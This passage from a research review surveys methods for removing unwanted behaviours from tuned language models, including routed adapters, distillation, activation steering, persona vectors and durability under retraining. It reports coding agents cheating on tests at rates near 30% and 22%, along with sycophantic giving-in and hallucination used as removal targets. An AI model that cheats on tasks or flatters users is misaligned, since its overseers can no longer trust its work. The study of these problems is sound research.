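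GRAFT can also remove useful abilities, because the removable adapter learns from honest answers too. On four altered versions of other coding tests, deleting the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. In two of six toy tasks with a much smaller model, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing when the model did not practise without the adapter during training.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on records of coding agents. Half of the records showed cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model did so on none of 99 tasks, while the model without fine-tuning and one trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%. The GRAFT model had therefore lost a tendency present before fine-tuning. The team notes that this may be undesirable, since the model was ignoring an instruction. Without the prompt, cheating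 rates were below about 5% for nearly all the methods, so the test barely distinguished between them.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning leaves a removable part

As a control, Ward and colleagues trained the same two adapters on the puzzles without routing, so both learned from every answer, and then deleted one. The model solved about as many puzzles as with GRAFT but still cheated in roughly 22% of answers, so ordinary training had not confined the cheating to the deleted adapter. However, the choice of adapter was arbitrary, since nothing in the training distinguished the two, and the team didn't search for a better part to delete. Deleting some other part of what the training changed might therefore have removed the cheating while preserving the model's ability to solve puzzles.

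Lin and colleagues searched for a compact form of the behaviour in R1-Distill-Llama 8B trained to refuse, freezing the change from ordinary fine-tuning and optimising only the mask. They could mask out only 28% to 34% of the change before the search stopped, compared with 81% when they trained the weights along with the mask, so the behaviour was evidently not that compact to begin with. But this search considered only rows and columns of weight matrices. A behaviour that is spread across the weights may still depend on a single direction in the activations, as some cases of emergent misalignment do.

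Compactness also mattered less than expected in this model. Changing the input brought one of the less compact versions (28% of the mask closed) slightly closer to the original than the compact one, with a KL divergence of 0.25 against 0.31. In Qwen3 0.6B, more compact versions returned closer to the original, but they were less faithful copies of the tuned model.

In LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning, an adapter is trained on a frozen model, so detaching the adapter removes everything it learned. Roland and colleagues found that such adapters worked about as well as their own modules when every document was labelled correctly. When half the labels were missing, the frozen model had already learned the unwanted subjects from unlabelled text. On a scale where 1 is the ability of a model trained on everything, it still scored 0.85 on those subjects, compared with 0.60 for the modular model.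 Detaching an adapter therefore removes only what the model first learned in fine-tuning, including anything useful.

Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee that an unwanted behaviour has its own removable part. It may still produce one by chance, as in the model where Jain and colleagues restored an old counting ability by deleting a few neurons, but developers would have to check each case. With routing, they know in advance which part to delete, though they must still test whether the deletion worked.

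### Distilling a suppressed model

Distillation can remove a capability without anyone locating it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions until the two were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did, so its weights had kept something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. A student with random starting weights, trained to copy the same predictions, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

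In practice, developers rarely have a model that never saw the unwanted material. The team therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with standard unlearning methods, then distilled that model into a fresh student. The student resisted relearning Korean far better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division, although less well when the unlearning method had damaged addition and subtraction.

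Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise, β sets its size and α controls how much of the old model to erase. At α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its old value, and distillation then repairs the damage. Raising α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

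This advantage differs from the one claimed for distilled models. The student lacks the capability because its teacher had stopped showing it, whereas the distilled reasoning models discussed earlier learned from a teacher that still showed its habits. Lee and colleagues removed capabilities rather than habits such as flattery, and a student could still learn to flatter users if its teacher did so now and then.

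The results were weaker in Gemma 2 2B, which the team had not pretrained themselves. Distillation slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that the student had too little training to recover, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as the original model was trained on.

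## Side effects and durability of removal in tuned models

Most studies that remove a behaviour test only tuned models, since those are the models people use. These studies can't show whether tuning made the behaviour easier to remove, but they can show the side effects of removal and whether it lasts. Scores on general exams usually change little, while related behaviours often change much more. Later fine-tuning can bring the removed behaviour back.

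### Kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps those related behaviours even on unusual or misleading inputs.

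Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight measured general specificity, two looked at related behaviours and none tested robustness.

In one experiment, researchers tried to stop instruction-tuned models from ignoring a passage in the prompt. Suppose a model remembers that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship and is asked who won that year. If the prompt includes a passage stating that Duke won, the model should answer "Duke". Without a passage, it should still answer "Arkansas", which tests control specificity. It should also answer "Arkansas" if the passage is about Kentucky winning in 1996, which tests robustness. The table shows accuracy before and after adding a difference-in-means direction.

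| Model | Relevant passage | MMLU | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 55% → 62% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 62% → 60% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 49% → 44% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 29% → 24% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

Steering seems to have made the models rely on any passage, relevant or not. Four other steering methods had the same problem, and across all five methods accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell by 10 to 25 points. Testing only general knowledge and questions without a passage would not have revealed this. Goyal and Daumé had derived the steering direction partly from examples without a passage to protect the model's memory, but this didn't protect it against misleading passages. When they steered models away from needless refusals, results on ordinary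 safety tests likewise changed little, but the models became easier to manipulate.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured side effects across seven areas of safety in three instruction-tuned models. They summarised the unintended changes as

E = √(mean of (y' − y)²)

where y and y' are a model's scores on a test before and after steering, and the mean covers every test outside the area they were steering. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% whatever the target. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, changed the most, along with moral and political judgements.

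Side effects also depended heavily on the target behaviour. Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target behaviour by E. When they ablated difference-in-means directions, this ratio was between 5.2 and 6.8 for social bias but between −0.7 and 0.5 for hallucination. A negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse. All three models were instruction-tuned, so tuning alone doesn't ensure that every behaviour can be removed with few side effects.

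### The same neurons in good and bad behaviour

Removing a behaviour can do damage even when very few neurons control it. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for neurons behind sycophancy by running a model on pairs of prompts, one with a true claim and one with a false claim. They measured the model's tendency to disagree as its average score for "No" minus its average score for "Yes", and gave each neuron n an importance of

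Iₙ = cₙ · Δaₙ

Here cₙ is how strongly the neuron's output pushes towards "No", and Δaₙ is how much its activity differs between the two prompts. A neuron that reacts strongly to the false claim but doesn't influence the answer scores zero. The score takes little compute but only identifies candidates, so the team ablated the highest-scoring neurons to test whether they mattered.

On 30 factual questions that Qwen3.5 2B had answered correctly, the model gave in 36.7% of the time when the user challenged it. Ablating 20 neurons reduced this to 0%, although with so few questions the true rate could be as high as 10%. But ablation also suppressed useful corrections. On 200 prompts containing common misconceptions, the model originally corrected the user 51.5% of the time, and ablating 10 neurons reduced this to 0%.

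Liu and colleagues suggest that these neurons make the model second-guess itself or the user. Second-guessing leads the model to correct a user's false statement, but also to give in when a user challenges a right answer. The ablated model still seemed to know the facts. When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, it first agreed, then explained that the capital was Paris.

Doubling the activity of 10 neurons had the opposite effect, raising the correction rate from 52% to 88%. If the explanation is right, doubling should also make the model give in more easily when challenged. Multiplying the neurons' activity by five made the text less coherent.

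The behaviour was more spread out in Qwen3 4B, where ablating 50 neurons reduced the rate of giving in from 60% to 16.7%. This model is both larger and from an earlier generation of Qwen, so its size may not be the reason.

The team also compared the weights of Qwen2.5 7B before and after tuning. None of the 50 neurons they had linked to refusals changed detectably, and all the changes above their threshold were in the attention layers. Smaller changes could have gone unnoticed, but the result resembles the earlier finding that tuning barely altered the hallucination neurons.

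### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on a much larger scale. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B along directions for about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness and conciseness. Another model scored the replies on 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the team fitted a straight line to the scores at five steering strengths. They defined the side effect as the slope multiplied by the range of strengths that left the text intact.

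Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, with replies becoming either more elaborate or more terse. An intervention against flattery could therefore make a model's explanations less thorough while leaving its knowledge intact.

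Side effects weren't always symmetric. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict these differences. Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

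This limits the calculation in section 2, which estimated damage from the overlap between a steering direction and the direction that later layers read. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by also estimating how the intervention changes on its way through the network. If vᵢ is the steering direction, W is a matrix that approximates the layers in between, and rⱼ is a direction that detects behaviour j in later activations, the predicted effect on behaviour j is

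rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

The calculation in section 2 leaves out W. Including it raised the correlation between predicted and actual side effects in every test, from 0.22–0.34 to 0.27–0.39. For the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common answer.

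The behaviour measured accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of effects, and the behaviour steered for only 5% to 15%, so almost any intervention easily disturbs some behaviours. Two studies could report very different damage simply because they measured different behaviours. The scores are also uncertain. When one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings agreed with those scores well enough to meet the team's standard on only four.

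### Subtracting a trait after training or adding it during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Developers can subtract a persona vector from the activations while a tuned model runs. If they know which trait a model might learn from a dataset, they can instead try to prevent this by adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, then stopping once training ends. Researchers call this preventative steering.

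Adding an unwanted trait during training sounds backwards, but a simple model shows why it might work. Suppose the training data push the model to express a trait at level t, and steering already supplies a of it. The weights then need to learn only

t − a

When the steering stops, the model expresses the trait at this lower level. Subtracting the trait during training would instead make the weights learn a higher level, t + a. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which steering away from misalignment during fine-tuning made the misalignment worse.

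Researchers compared the two methods by teaching Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. The training also made the model hallucinate more on other questions. For each method, they used the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

| Version of the model | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% | – |
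| After ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | – |
| Trait subtracted after training | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Trait added during training | 79% | Largely unchanged |

Fine-tuning had made the model hallucinate more. When the researchers subtracted this trait afterwards, the model also lost most of its new knowledge, keeping only 31 of the 87 points it had gained on new facts. The experiments on emergent misalignment did not include a comparable test.

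The intervention may have been unusually disruptive because the researchers steered every layer. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) chose layers more selectively and found only small changes in MMLU scores when steering personality traits in two instruction-tuned models. However, those models hadn't just learned new facts, so the study couldn't detect this kind of loss.

Preventative steering also has side effects that a knowledge exam doesn't detect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the fine-tuning raised the intended trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained with the strongest steering, and how often the models answered harmful requests on one safety test, both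 without steering and with the strongest.

| Model | Trait in training data | Trait remaining | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
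| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed safety far more than it changed hallucination. Safety mostly improved, but the hallucination data had made the models much less safe, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage. MMLU scores did not reflect the change in safety, varying by at most 2.1 points as steering strength increased. For sycophancy, results differed between safety tests. Qwen2.5 14B showed no change on the test in the table, but on another test its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

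Preventative steering removed less of the trait here than in the experiment with new facts, perhaps because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer. They ran each condition once, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Their "fine-tuned base model" is an instruction-tuned model with further training, so the study doesn't include a model that was only pretrained.

### Finding unexpected side effects

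Tests can't reveal damage that nobody thought to test for. In *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to find such damage by model diffing. Their method, MNEME, runs the original and changed models on general text and trains a small network to represent both models' activations with one dictionary of features. It then estimates whether each feature became stronger or weaker. Another language model describes the features in words and assigns them to subjects such as chemistry or law.

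The researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from three chat models, then checked which subjects on MMLU had suffered. MNEME identified roughly nine-tenths of them, compared with about half for random guessing. However, the measure was

(damaged subjects that MNEME flagged) / (all damaged subjects)

MNEME's score alone doesn't show that it can distinguish damaged subjects from unharmed ones, because a method that flagged every subject would score 100%. MNEME was less successful at identifying the harmful behaviours in a model with emergent misalignment. For ordinary instruction tuning that weakened safety, asking GPT-4o to guess the effects worked about as well as MNEME.

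Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A chemistry feature may weaken when the model's chemistry score falls without being the cause, but the method could still suggest what to test next. It needs only the models before and after an intervention, so researchers could use it on edited base models as well as chat models.

### Whether removal survives further training

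Developers often fine-tune a model again after changing its behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering would survive this. In five instruction-tuned models, they reduced long-windedness by strengthening a direction d for brevity in the weights that write to the residual stream:

W' = W + a·d(dᵀW)

Here a sets the strength. This edit worked, shortening answers from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on average, whereas the attempts to edit misalignment out of a model's weights failed. The team then trained all the weights further, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on human preferences. Neither dataset was meant to undo the edit. The table shows average answer length in tokens when the user asked for a brief summary.

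| Model | Original | After edit | After edit and supervised fine-tuning | After edit and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The share of the edit's effect that survives is

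P = (L_original − L_later) / (L_original − L_edited)

where L is the average length. In SOLAR, P was −0.03 after supervised fine-tuning, so the edit's effect had vanished. In Qwen3, P was 0.29, although its answers were so short to begin with that this represents a change of only about 10 tokens. The effect survived fully in the three Llama models.

Some of this apparent durability could come from the new training data. Two of the Llama models gave even shorter answers after supervised fine-tuning than after the edit, so training on that data may itself shorten answers. Glass and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone shortened unedited models' answers much less, but they didn't report the same check for supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the results don't show that one preserves edits better than the other.

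A second edit, which reduced refusals, lost most of its effect after supervised fine-tuning but almost none after reinforcement learning. The supervised data included a small number of refusals, which may have been enough to restore the behaviour because the models had already learned to refuse in earlier training.

The edits remained in the weights even when the behaviour returned. Further training reversed less than 1% of any edit, and the amount reversed had no significant correlation with how much of the behaviour came back. Training must therefore have restored the behaviour in some other way. For example, if an edit deletes the direction that produces a behaviour, later training could rebuild the behaviour at full strength along a different direction, and deleting the original direction again would do nothing. Glass and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, though they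 didn't test it by steering the retrained models. After further training, developers would need to retest the behaviour itself rather than only check that the edit is still there.

### Why low damage in a tuned model isn't enough

To judge whether tuning made removal cleaner, we need to know how much damage the same removal does to the base model (section 1). *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) tests only instruction-tuned models, four from three families. Such a study can show which steering method does the least damage to tuned models, but testing more of them wouldn't show how much damage steering does to their base versions.

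Standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks may also be too insensitive to detect a difference in side effects between tuned and base models. If scores barely move under most interventions, a tuned model's stable score is weak evidence that its behaviour was unusually easy to separate from its other abilities. The base model's score might be just as stable, and both models could have lost something the benchmarks don't measure.

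More sensitive tests have a different problem, because a model can lose only the abilities it has. If an intervention reduces the share of instructions a tuned model follows from 80% to 60%, the model loses 20 points. A base model that follows 10% can't lose more than 10 points, even if the intervention is far more destructive. Dividing each loss by the starting score helps, but when that score is near zero, noise makes the result unreliable.

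Pretraining may also partly explain why removing a behaviour from a tuned model does little damage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their experiments on persona directions in Apertus 8B, another open model, and found that directions from its base checkpoints could steer the instruction-tuned version. Directions from later checkpoints generally worked better, and directions for an evil character had almost no effect if taken before 13 trillion tokens of training. If pretraining had already separated such a trait from useful behaviour, removing it from the tuned model would do little damage, but not because of the tuning.

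The studies of matched pairs discussed earlier include base models, but they mostly measured fluency or one other ability. A fuller comparison could score both versions of a model on a long list of behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did, and allow the same amount of damage in each. The method in *CANS* (2026) could limit damage this way, since it steers neurons within a fixed budget for changes to the model's other predictions. *CANS* found that these changes tracked the loss of general ability. Base models rarely show some behaviours, which would still limit what the comparison could cover.
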